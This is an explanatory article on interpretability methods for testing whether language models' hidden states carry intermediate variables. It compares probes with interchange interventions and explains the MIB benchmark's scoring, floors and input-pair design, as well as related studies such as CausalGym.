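# Measuring whether a language model's hidden states carry the intermediate variables of a task

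## What it means for a hidden state to carry a variable

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. One question in the field is whether a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes the same intermediate quantities that a person would. For example, someone adding 17 and 25 on paper adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down the 2, carries the 1, and adds it to the tens digits to get 4. The carried 1 appears in neither the question nor the answer. A language model that replies 42 may have computed the carry too, or it may have memorised the sum, or estimated the total as roughly 40 and separately worked out that the last digit has to be 2.

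The reply is 42 in every case, so researchers have to examine the model's internal state while it runs. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned tests of this kind into a shared benchmark, and the carried digit is one of the quantities it tests for. But "the model computes the carry" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

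### Inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or numbers. Llama 3.1 treats 25 as a single token, while Mueller and colleagues note that Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 give each digit its own. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The running list at each token position is called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads, which are units within a layer, do part of this computation by bringing information from other positions to the current one. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a prediction of the next token.

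A hidden vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position for one input. In a mid-sized model it has a few thousand entries. A site is the place where a researcher reads or alters the computation, usually a layer and a token position but sometimes the output of an attention head.

The variables a hidden state can hold depend on its position, because these models process tokens from left to right. In "17+25=", the hidden vector at the token 17 cannot reflect anything about 25. The carry could first exist at 25, which is where Mueller and colleagues place it in the diagram explaining their benchmark.

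### Decodable but unused

Suppose a researcher suspects that the hidden vector at the second number, in some middle layer, holds the carry. The obvious check is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the vector whether the sum has a carry. To train it, the researcher runs the model on a few thousand sums, stores the hidden vector from each, and labels it 1 if the sum has a carry and 0 otherwise. If the probe does well on new sums, the carry is decodable from that layer and position.

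Even if a classifier can predict the carry from a hidden state, the model's later layers may not use the carry. If they do, they might use it for something other than its role in paper-and-pencil addition, where one is added to the tens digit and the units digit is left alone.

A probe can find a variable in a hidden state even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a toy network's hidden vector has two entries, the carry and the full total, and its output layer prints the second and ignores the first. On 17 + 25, the vector is (1, 42) and the network prints 42. A probe finds the carry with perfect accuracy, but overwriting the first entry with 0 or 900 doesn't change the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, a small network that adds three digits. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two digits, another holds the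 third digit, and another holds the complete sum, but the output depends only on the complete sum.

A probe can also mislead by computing the variable itself. If a vector holds only the two units digits, such as (7, 5), a linear classifier, the simplest kind of probe, can learn to answer 1 whenever the digits add up to at least 10. It then recovers the carry every time, even though the network has not computed it. Because the carry depends only on the input, a probe can mislead in this way on any vector that preserves the input in readable form.

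### Swapping a value between two runs

To find out whether the model uses a value, researchers have to change the value and see what happens to the output. The standard method is an interchange intervention, which takes the new value from a second run of the same model. The researcher alters the model's run on a base input, using the value from its run on a source input (which Mueller and colleagues call the counterfactual input). In their example, the base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=".

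1. Run the model on the source, 30 + 47. The units digits are 0 and 7, so there is no carry.
2. Store the hidden vector at the chosen site.
3. Start a run on the base, 17 + 25, where 7 and 5 do produce a carry.
4. When this run reaches the same site, overwrite its vector with the stored one and let the later layers carry on from there.
5. Read the output.

The researcher then makes the same swap in the pencil method. With the carry set to 0 instead of 1, the units digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the predicted output is 32.

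The wrong answer 32 is informative because the model has to combine the digits of the base with the carry of the source to get it. If the swap had no effect, the model would still answer 42, and if the source determined the whole answer, it would answer 77. Overwriting the entire hidden vector at the second number in step 4 would import the 47 too, since the vector presumably holds the number itself as well as any carry. The benchmarks therefore usually swap only the part of the vector that is supposed to hold the variable.

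Researchers also change hidden vectors in other ways, such as setting them to zero or adding noise, and the popular term activation patching covers these methods as well as interchange interventions. Mueller and colleagues build their evaluations on values from other inputs, citing an argument from several earlier studies that a component then takes only values it would really take on some input. The later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation, so if the output collapses when they do, the collapse is hard to interpret.

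### The matching condition

A single result of 32 is weak evidence that the model uses the value as the algorithm does. The agreement has to hold across inputs, a requirement spelled out by the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the causal facts about a neural network are, in one sense, already known, since every weight and activation can be inspected. But people still need a simpler account that they can follow and that is true of the network. The paper's aim is a criterion that rules out accounts that are merely plausible.

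The simpler account takes the form of a high-level causal model: a small algorithm, written by the investigator, with named variables and a rule for computing each one. The carry is a causal variable in such a model. In words, the criterion is that swapping the variable in the algorithm and swapping the corresponding site in the network always lead to the same output. Write $H$ for the algorithm, $N$ for the network, $X$ for the variable and $L$ for the site. Let $H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the algorithm's output on base input $b$ when $X$ has the value it takes on source input $s$, and let $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output on $b$ when $L$ has the value it takes on $s$. Then the condition is

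$$H_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s.$$

The left-hand side is the counterfactual label, which is 32 for the pair above. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition requires only that the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It tests more than this when the two inputs differ. An algorithm with several intermediate variables needs a site for each of them. No trained model of any size meets the condition on every pair, so in practice researchers report the share of pairs on which it holds.

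This criterion discards much of the network's detail. Geiger and colleagues divide the step from network to algorithm into three operations. Marginalisation drops every part of the network that corresponds to no variable. Variable merge treats the many numbers at a site as one variable. Value merge groups that variable's possible values into as few bins as the algorithm needs, so that all vectors the model produces on sums with a carry count as "1" and those it produces on sums without one count as "0".

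If two inputs gave the same vector but had different carries, the vectors could not be sorted this way and the abstraction would fail. So a site that meets the condition must contain the value in some recoverable form. At least in principle, a successful swap therefore implies what a probe is meant to establish, but the reverse does not hold, as the toy network with the vector (1, 42) shows.

The 2021 paper illustrates the condition with an algorithm that adds three digits by first adding $x$ and $y$ and then adding $z$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, where the base alone gives 6. An algorithm that adds $y$ and $z$ first also gives 12 when its intermediate sum is replaced, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A network that outputs 12 after the swap is therefore consistent with both algorithms. With source (4, 5, 9),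 the first algorithm would still give 12, but the second would give 15. This is why the formula needs its "for all", and why the choice of pairs matters when there are too many to run.

### Probes against swaps in BERT

The same 2021 paper compared probing with interchange interventions on a real model. Geiger and colleagues took BERT, an older language model, and trained it further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their sentence pairs came from templates full of quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

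The dataset was suitable because an explicit algorithm had produced its labels. The algorithm compares the two sentences word by word, then phrase by phrase, moving up a tree to the relation between the whole sentences. Every node of the tree is therefore a candidate causal variable. For example, one node holds the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" being narrower than "idea". BERT reached 88.5% on the hardest test split. A BiLSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, reached 46.3%, although it had fitted its training data almost perfectly.

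For the swaps, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples and used each as base and as source for all the others, giving a million ordered pairs for each combination of node and site. They considered only examples that the network had classified correctly. Since they did not expect the matching condition to hold everywhere, they searched at each site for the largest set of examples in which every pair met the condition in both directions. In BERT, these sets contained a substantial share of the examples for nearly all nodes of the tree, but they were much smaller in the BiLSTM.

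The researchers trained one linear classifier for each node and site, using 12,800 examples. For the object noun phrases, these probes could detect the relation at nearly every location tested, but the swaps succeeded at only a few. The largest matching set was in the fourth layer, above the adjective modifying the first sentence's object. At most locations where a probe could detect the relation, replacing the vector did not change BERT's answer in the way the algorithm required. This remained true after the researchers corrected for memorisation by subtracting the accuracy that the same kind of probe reached on randomly assigned labels.

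Two details weaken the positive half of this result. First, a matching set needed only one pair for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer. In all the other pairs the prediction could be "no change", and a site that BERT ignores passes those pairs because swapping it leaves the answer unchanged. (The success rates reported beside the probe results are stricter, since they count only swaps that should change the label.) Second, BERT's training data included the phrase pairs by themselves, each labelled with its relation, and without them test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. BERT was therefore trained directly on the intermediate values that the researchers later found in it. A model trained only on whole problems and final answers is a harder case. Neither detail affects the contrast between the two methods, in which the probes succeeded at far more sites than the swaps for the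 same variable in the same network.

### A puzzle solver in 2026

A more recent study outside language models, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), examined a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudokus and mazes by refining two internal states, one high-level and one low-level, over up to 16 rounds. Linear probes on the high-level state detected whether a digit clashed with another in its row, column or box. Their accuracy rose from about 74% after the first round to about 88% after the last. In the mazes, a probe classified the network's path from start to goal as valid or invalid with 95.7% accuracy. However, the network drew a valid path in more than 92% of mazes, so a classifier that always answered "valid" would have been nearly as accurate.

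A linear probe picks out a direction in the space of hidden vectors, the one along which "clash" and "no clash" differ most for the classifier. Rodrigues and Kang removed that direction from the state and let the network continue. If $z$ is the state and $\hat{w}$ the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the operation is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Removing the direction that the probe had found had almost no effect on how well the network solved its puzzles, and removing randomly chosen directions had about the same effect. Zeroing the entire high-level state in every round lowered the network's per-cell Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 percentage points, from 81.8%. The network therefore relies on the high-level state, but not measurably on the direction the probe found in it.

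I would be wrong to conclude from this that the network ignores clashes.

 

Removing one direction from the hidden state gives only limited evidence about whether the network uses information about clashes. The state has 512 entries at each position, so the network could record clashes along several directions, and removing one would leave the others in place. Probes trained from different random seeds also gave only partly similar directions, with an average similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means identical.

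Rodrigues and Kang also replaced the high-level state during one Sudoku with the state from a different Sudoku. The output shifted towards the constraints of the donor puzzle, even overwriting some of the digits given at the start. When they did this at the fourth step, accuracy on the original puzzle fell by 60.6 points from 78.3%. The state therefore carries something specific to the puzzle, and the network uses it. The experiment doesn't establish whether the network uses information about clashes. Testing that would require an algorithm that predicts which digits should change when only the record of clashes changes, and the experiment didn't have one.

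## Choosing the variable and the input pairs that test it

Unlike the Sudoku experiment, the causal variable track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, provides a small algorithm with named variables for each task and a fixed set of input pairs for testing them. MIB's second track compares ways of finding the components and connections that a model needs for a task, and it doesn't use named variables. A researcher who enters the causal variable track chooses a site and a feature map, a function that re-expresses the hidden vector in new coordinates so that a swap can replace only some of them. The benchmark's code then runs and scores the swaps.

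The track has five tasks:

| Task | Example | Variables | Training / validation examples | Test examples (public / private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | "17+25=" | the carry | 34,400 / 4,920 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Colour questions (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | position and letter of the right option | 110 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Science questions (ARC Easy) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four options | position and letter of the right option | 2,251 / 570 | 1,188 / 1,188 |
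| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | identity and position of the repeated name | 10,000 / 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| RAVEL | "Paris is on the continent of" | country, continent and language of a city | 100,000 / 16,000 | 1,000 in total |

Mueller and colleagues included addition and indirect object identification because interpretability researchers had already studied both at length. They added the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had studied them less, and methods developed on the same few tasks may improve only on those tasks.

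Researchers use the training examples to fit a feature map, the validation examples to adjust its settings, and the public test set to check their progress. To get a score on the private test set, which they never see, they upload the feature map, its inverse and the code that picks the token positions. For indirect object identification, the private sentences contain names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, so a feature map that only works for familiar names would lose points there. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used the benchmark. Only one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods, so most of the scores in the report are still baselines that Mueller and colleagues ran.

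The benchmark covers four open models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the others from 2024. All four are much smaller and several generations older than the models behind the leading chatbots of 2026. The tests need direct access to hidden vectors, so outside researchers can't run them on a model that a company offers only as a service. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from the larger models in their set. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model may likewise not carry over to a much larger one.

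### Where candidate variables come from

The simplest source of a variable is a textbook, which is where the carry comes from. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms they wrote down may not exist in the models in exactly that form.

Variables can also come from earlier studies of a model's internals. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues took their two variables from Wang and colleagues' 2023 analysis of GPT-2 Small, which had traced both signals to four attention heads. Other researchers had also proposed algorithms similar to the one Mueller and colleagues used for multiple choice.

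A third approach is to work out statistically which quantities predict the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and then test those quantities with swaps. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* for questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". They used seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all newer than MIB's models and most of them larger.

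The textbook method is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the sizes of their units in metres. The first length is larger when this margin is positive:

$$\text{margin} = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. Using base-10 logarithms, the number difference for 110 cm and 1.2 m is about 1.96 and the unit difference is −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

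Converting first groups the four terms differently, as $(\log r_1 + \log s_1) - (\log r_2 + \log s_2)$, but the total is the same. A model that followed either route exactly would always give the right answer, so we could not tell from its answers which route it took. The two ways of adding three digits in the previous section present the same difficulty. However, the models do make mistakes, and those mistakes contain information about the route.

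Sasaki and colleagues first sorted 5,000 comparisons by margin. In all seven models, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. Most errors occurred when the number difference and the unit difference pointed in opposite directions and nearly cancelled.

They then fitted linear regressions, each with a different set of inputs, to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other, measured by the log-probabilities it gave them. On metric lengths, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the exact margin explained 69% of the variation in preference on new comparisons, and using the two lengths on a common scale did no better. A regression using only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 82%, and adding the rough sizes of the two differences raised this to 84%.

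The gap was much wider for near-ties (margins between −0.2 and 0.2), where the exact margin explained 2% of the variation and the rough sizes explained 75%. Part of that gap is expected, because the margin varies too little in this range to explain much. But the 75% still means that when two lengths are nearly equal, the model's preference follows which number and which unit look bigger.

A regression shows only that a quantity predicts the output, so the researchers turned to swaps. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns from examples which part of a hidden vector to swap for each variable. Each test took the number difference from one source input and the unit difference from another. For example:

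1. The base is "110 cm or 1.2 m", and the right answer is 1.2 m.
2. The first source is "2 cm or 50 cm", which has a number difference of about −1.4.
3. The second source is "3 km or 8 m", which has a unit difference of 3.
4. The sum is 1.6, which is positive, so the algorithm predicts that the model will now choose the first length in the base, 110 cm.

Half of the swaps were predicted to change the answer, so chance was 50%. At the last token of the second unit, where the effect was strongest, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the predicted answer in about 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run. The researchers repeated the test with other variables, including the two lengths on a common scale and the four separate terms of the margin. These also beat chance but scored lower at every layer reported for that model.

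The swaps are stronger evidence for the choice of variables than for the whole account. Step 4 predicts the answer by adding the two differences exactly, so the swap test doesn't check whether the model works with rough versions of them, as the regressions had suggested. Sasaki and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't single out one mechanism. The analysis covers only models that answer immediately. When they gave a reasoning version of Qwen3 the lengths 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it wrote out the conversion to 45.97 mm and got the comparison right.

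### A multiple-choice question in full

For a given variable, the input pairs determine what a successful swap can show. The multiple-choice tasks are the clearest example because their algorithm has only two steps.

In the colour questions, the prompt states the answer, so the model needs no outside knowledge. Each question has one right colour and three wrong ones in random order. The science questions have the same format but need some grade-school knowledge. Mueller and colleagues use one algorithm for both:

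1. Find the position of the right option in the list, a number from 1 to 4. This is the variable $X_{\text{Order}}$.
2. Look up the letter at that position. This is the variable $O_{\text{Answer}}$, which is also the output.

The algorithm treats $X_{\text{Order}}$ as a lookup table from questions to positions, so it doesn't explain the first step, in which the model recognises the right option. For science questions, such as where tigers get their stripes, even a perfect score would be evidence only about how the model gets from "the fourth option" to "D".

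The two variables are hard to separate in ordinary questions because the fourth option is always D. One of the benchmark's colour questions includes the fact that salmon meat is pink, and the task is to choose its colour from A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The right answer is D. For this base question, Mueller and colleagues provide source questions that move the right option, change the letters, or do both. The last two columns of the table show what the algorithm predicts for the base question after each swap.

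| What the source changes | Options in the source | Answer to the source | Base answer after swapping $X_{\text{Order}}$ | Base answer after swapping $O_{\text{Answer}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A gray, B black, **C pink**, D white | C | C | C |
| Letters | E gray, Z black, F white, **L pink** | L | D | L |
| Position and letters | E gray, Z black, **F pink**, L white | F | C | F |

In the bottom row, pink is the third option in the source, and its letter is F. Swapping $X_{\text{Order}}$ puts the position 3 into the base run, so the prediction is C, the third letter in the base. Swapping $O_{\text{Answer}}$ inserts the letter itself, so the prediction is F, even though F isn't among the base question's options.

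When only the position changes, both predictions are C. If a researcher swaps the part of a hidden vector that they believe holds the position and gets C every time, that part may just as well hold the letter. Running more pairs of this kind would not show which one it holds.

Drawing pairs at random from ordinary questions would not separate the two variables either. Every source would have the letters A to D in the usual order, so the third position would always go with C. Sources with unusual letters break this link. Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling pairs can leave out crucial cases like these.

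Changing only the letters leaves the right option fourth, so swapping $X_{\text{Order}}$ replaces 4 with 4 and the algorithm predicts D, the answer the model would have given anyway. A site that the model ignores therefore passes these pairs, as in the BERT study. If the three kinds of pair count equally, such a site would score about a third on $X_{\text{Order}}$ without holding anything. These pairs can still catch a site that holds the letter as well as the position, because swapping it may make the model answer L, which counts as wrong.

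The pairs that change both the position and the letter are the most informative, because a site that holds the position gives C, a site that holds the letter gives F, and a site that the model doesn't use gives D. In their main results, however, Mueller and colleagues average over all three kinds of pair, so a middling score could come from different patterns of success and failure.

The science questions work the same way. In the tiger question, the right option, "from its parents", is fourth in the base. In one source, it is second and has the letter H. The algorithm therefore predicts B after swapping $X_{\text{Order}}$ and H after swapping $O_{\text{Answer}}$.

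The benchmark also includes colour questions that change the object or its colour, and questions with the digits 1 to 4 in place of letters. Mueller and colleagues don't use these to test the two variables. They made no content changes to the science questions, because those questions share no template in which one word could replace another.

The site also affects what a successful swap means. Mueller and colleagues try two token positions at every layer, the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option. That letter differs between inputs. It is the token D in the base above and the token C in the source with only the position changed, so the benchmark lets the researcher's code choose the token separately for each input.

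That code must be given the right answer to find the token. When the model reaches the letter D, it has not yet read "pink". The vector at D can record that this is the fourth option, but it can record that this is the right one only if the model has already ruled out the other three. A successful swap of $X_{\text{Order}}$ at that token is therefore evidence that the model labels its options by position and uses the labels later. Evidence that the model has chosen an option has to come from the last token, after it has read the whole question.

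### Leaving out the questions a model gets wrong

Mueller and colleagues score only the examples in which the model correctly answers the base input and every source input used with it. Their algorithms always give the right answer, so if the model gets an input wrong, its answer differs from theirs even before any swap.

Less obviously, wrong answers to the source can make a working swap count as a failure. Suppose the model answers B to the salmon question in which pink has moved to third place. Its hidden state presumably records position 2, so if the researcher swaps that state into the base run, the model answers B. The algorithm computes position 3 for the source and therefore predicts C. The pair counts as a failure even though the site held the variable the researcher was looking for. Filtering out pairs with wrong answers makes a failed swap more likely to mean that the site or the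 algorithm is wrong.

The benchmark applies a similar rule to whole tasks. Arad and colleagues state that both they and Mueller and colleagues focus on combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%. On the public test sets, the models had these accuracies:

| Model | Addition | Colour questions | Science questions (ARC Easy) | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | 6% | 3% | 92% |
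| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 37% | 100% | 73% | 99% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65% | 100% | 79% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 92% | 93% | 71% |

GPT-2 Small is excluded from every task except indirect object identification. The answer format doesn't fully explain its poor performance on the colour questions. Even when Mueller and colleagues took the most probable of the four option letters as the model's answer, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

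They don't apply the threshold strictly. They include results for Gemma-2 on addition, at 65%, and for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on RAVEL, at 70.5% and 66.5% respectively. They argue that the RAVEL figures are good for a task with so many possible countries and languages. They still remove the examples that each model got wrong.

Unfamiliar letters make some models fail the colour questions. Qwen-2.5 answers every ordinary colour question correctly, but only 52% when the letters change and 60% when the position changes too. Gemma-2 falls from 100% to 70% and 74%, while Llama-3.1 still gets 90% and 98%. The questions with changed letters separate the two variables, so for the smaller models the filter removes many of the most useful pairs. On a test set of 50 questions, Qwen-2.5 would have about 26 left with only the letters changed, and each would count for nearly four percentage points. The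 remaining questions are also those the model got right despite the unfamiliar letters, so its behaviour on them may not be typical.

The larger drawback is that the benchmark can't explain a model's errors, though Mueller and colleagues mention this as a possible extension. In the study of lengths, the exact margin and the rough cues differed most as predictors on near-ties, where the models also made most of their mistakes. If Sasaki and colleagues had kept only the correct answers, they would have discarded much of the evidence that led them to the number difference and the unit difference. Swaps can still distinguish two algorithms on questions that the model answers correctly, but someone has to think of the second algorithm first. For Gemma-2 on addition, the filter removes at least a third of the sums, along with any evidence the wrong answers might have provided about how the model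 adds.

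## Interchange accuracy and the other scores

Each pair that survives the filter gives one result: the altered model either produces the counterfactual label or it doesn't. Researchers call the share of pairs on which it does the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In the notation of the matching condition, with $D$ for the set of tested pairs, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

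The term in the sum is 1 when the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 when they don't.

Four invented pairs for the carry show how the score behaves. The last three columns give the model's output after a swap at each of three imaginary sites.

| Base | Source | Counterfactual label | Site holding the carry, imperfectly | Site the model ignores | Site holding the whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
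| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 (no carry) | 32 | 32 | 42 | 77 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 38 + 14 (carry) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 52 |
| 21 + 34 = 55 | 46 + 27 (carry) | 65 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| 21 + 34 = 55 | 50 + 12 (no carry) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 62 |
| **IIA** | | | **75%** | **50%** | **0%** |

The ignored site gets 50% because two of the four labels are the answers the model would have given without the swap. The site that holds the whole sum gets 0%, although the model clearly uses it. So a useless site does not score zero, and a score near zero means the swap changes the output in the wrong way.

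### The do-nothing floor

The do-nothing floor is the IIA of an intervention that leaves the output unchanged. Since the filter keeps only inputs that the model answers correctly, the floor is the share of pairs on which the algorithm also predicts no change:

$$f = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = H(b)\,\big].$$

The floor depends only on the mix of pairs, so anyone can calculate it before running the model. For the position variable $X_{\text{Order}}$, the pairs in which only the letters change set the floor at one third, because Mueller and colleagues weight the three kinds of pair equally.

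For the carry, half of the pairs have randomly chosen sources. The other half have sources that flip the carry, such as 11 + 71 for the base 17 + 75, so the answer should always change. (One sentence in the MIB paper describes these sources as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example and its appendix contradict that.) Of the 100 combinations of two units digits, 45 produce a carry, so the two sums in a random pair have the same carry with probability $0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505$. Since random pairs make up half of the total, the floor is about 25%.

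In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured these floors while testing a new way to find the part of a vector to swap. With no intervention, Gemma-2 scored 33.3% on the position variable in the colour questions. They also swapped random subspaces, which are sets of directions picked at random in the hidden vector. These swaps averaged 33% on the position in every model and both multiple-choice tasks, and 26% on the carry in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

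Swapping a random subspace scores about the same as doing nothing only if the subspace is small. The random subspace had 16 directions out of a few thousand for the position and the carry, but half of all the directions for the answer letter $O_{\text{Answer}}$. The expected answer changes in nearly every pair for that variable, so doing nothing would score close to zero, yet the random subspaces averaged between 7% and 19%. Presumably half of the vector, however chosen, carries over a good deal of the source's answer.

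Other tasks have different floors. In RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about an attribute other than the one being swapped, and their answers should stay the same, so the floor is at least 50%. Random subspaces averaged 50% to 51% for a city's country, 55% to 56% for its language and 61% to 62% for its continent. These averages probably differ because two cities share a continent more often than a country. Muratore and Mathis found that doing nothing scores 100% for the identity of the repeated name in indirect object identification, because none of the swaps should change which name the model prefers. Mueller and colleagues score that task by squared error instead.

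A score of 60% would therefore be well above the floor for the carry and no better than a random swap for the continent. One way to put scores on a common footing is to rescale them so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100%:

$$a = \frac{\text{IIA} - f}{1 - f}.$$

If a swap passes every pair that should stay the same, $a$ is its success rate on the pairs that should change. Neither paper reports $a$. The last column below is calculated from the layer-averaged scores Mueller and colleagues published for swapping the whole vector and for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the part to swap.

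| Variable and model | Swap | Published IIA | Floor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, science questions, Gemma-2 | DAS | 76% | 33% | 64% |
| Position, science questions, Gemma-2 | Whole vector | 43% | 33% | 15% |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | DAS | 54% | 25% | 39% |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | Whole vector | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | DAS | 31% | 25% | 8% |

Most of the whole-vector swap's 43% score for the position comes from pairs on which the swap should change nothing, so the swap is less successful than the score suggests. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results for the carry as "at chance", which fits the rescaled score of 8% much better than the raw 31%.

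The rescaling can mislead when a swap disturbs answers that should stay the same. Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS on the position variable in the colour questions, at one site in Gemma-2, and reported each kind of pair separately. The swaps succeeded on 100% of the pairs that changed only the position, 89.5% of those that changed only the letters, and 85.6% of those that changed both. The average is 91.7%, which rescales to about 88%. But the success rate was about 93% on the two kinds of pair where the answer should change. The rescaled score is lower because it counts failures on letter-only pairs, where the answer should stay the same, as failures to change the answer. Reporting a separate score for each kind of pair avoids this.

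### Which layer, which token, which answer

A benchmark has to turn scores from many sites into one number. Mueller and colleagues take the highest IIA across token positions at each layer. They report the average of these scores over all layers, with the best single layer's score in brackets.

The average over layers and the best layer's score can rank methods differently. For the answer letter in the science questions, swapping Gemma-2's whole vector, the crudest method, averages 63% but reaches 100% at the best layer, while DAS averages 88% and reaches 94%. Mueller and colleagues explain that swapping the whole vector is logically guaranteed to succeed in the last layer at the last token, because the model computes its next token directly from that vector. Copying the vector from the source therefore copies the source's answer, which for this variable is the counterfactual label.

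The average over layers has a different weakness. If a model works out the right option halfway through its layers, even a perfect method could find the position only in the later half, so its average would be mediocre. This matters little when researchers compare methods on the same model, since every method is tested on the same layers, but it matters more when they use the average to measure how well the algorithm describes the model. For that purpose, a plot of the score at every layer is more useful than either summary.

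Muratore and Mathis trained 52 to 96 swaps for each combination of model and variable, one for every layer and token position. If the same test pairs are used both to pick the best swap and to score it, its score will tend to be too high, especially with few pairs, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

Scores also depend on what counts as the right output. MIB has the altered model answer freely and checks for the expected answer. If the label is 32, an output of 33 fails, as does 77. In Gemma-2, where each digit is a separate token, a swap can change the tens digit correctly and still fail because of a later digit. Muratore and Mathis tried a more lenient rule, which checks only whether the altered model gives a higher probability to the sum with the carry or the sum without it. At layer 19 of Gemma-2, the same swap scored 46.3% under MIB's rule and 71.3% under theirs.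 They conclude that the swap transfers the carry, but that the model often then writes a number that is neither of the two sums. The scores aren't directly comparable, because with only two candidates, a swap that randomly changed which sum was more probable would score about 50%.

The choice of score can also affect which training method looks better. Muratore and Mathis trained swaps on the science questions in two ways, using either the right answers or Gemma-2's own answer probabilities as the target. Training on right answers did slightly better on MIB's score, at 71.5% against 70.0%, though each figure varied by more than a point between training runs. They also took 111 new pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly, and counted how often the altered model gave that same wrong answer. On this measure, training on the model's own probabilities reached 85.9%, against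 72.1% for training on right answers. The second comparison seems more relevant for finding out what state the model was in, but MIB's filter removes such pairs.

### A graded score for grammar

IIA gives no credit for a swap that weakens the model's original answer without overturning it, but the score used in an earlier benchmark, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), does. *CausalGym* has 29 tasks about English grammar, 28 of them adapted from the SyntaxGym test suite. Each task consists of pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in one grammatical feature and call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", while "The authors near the senators" calls for "are".

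Let $y_b$ be the word that fits the base and $y_s$ the word that fits the source. If $p$ gives the model's probabilities before the swap and $p^*$ its probabilities after, the score for one pair is the log odds-ratio

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right).$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to "is" and 0.1 to "are" when given the singular subject. The first fraction is 6. After a swap with the plural sentence, it assigns 0.2 to "is" and 0.4 to "are", so the second fraction is 2. The score is $\log 12$, or about 2.5 with natural logarithms. A weaker swap might leave "is" at 0.3 and raise "are" to 0.25. "Is" would still be more likely, so the swap would fail under exact match, but its log odds-ratio would be $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

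A swap that has no effect scores 0, whatever the mix of pairs. The swap should change the answer in every CausalGym pair, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a swap leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

The scale also has no upper limit, and the score depends on how confident the model was before the swap. If the model initially prefers "is" by 1,000 to 1, a swap that makes the two words equally likely scores 6.9. If it initially prefers "is" by 6 to 1, a swap that completely reverses the preference scores only 3.6. A few confident cases can therefore produce a high average over many sentences, and a difference between two models may partly reflect how confident each one was.

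Arora and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing a single direction to swap in the residual stream, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs for each direction. They took the score at the best position in the sentence for each layer and averaged over layers, much as MIB does. DAS scored much higher than the other methods. In the largest model it scored 9.95, compared with 3.42 for the direction found by a linear probe and 0.01 for a random direction.

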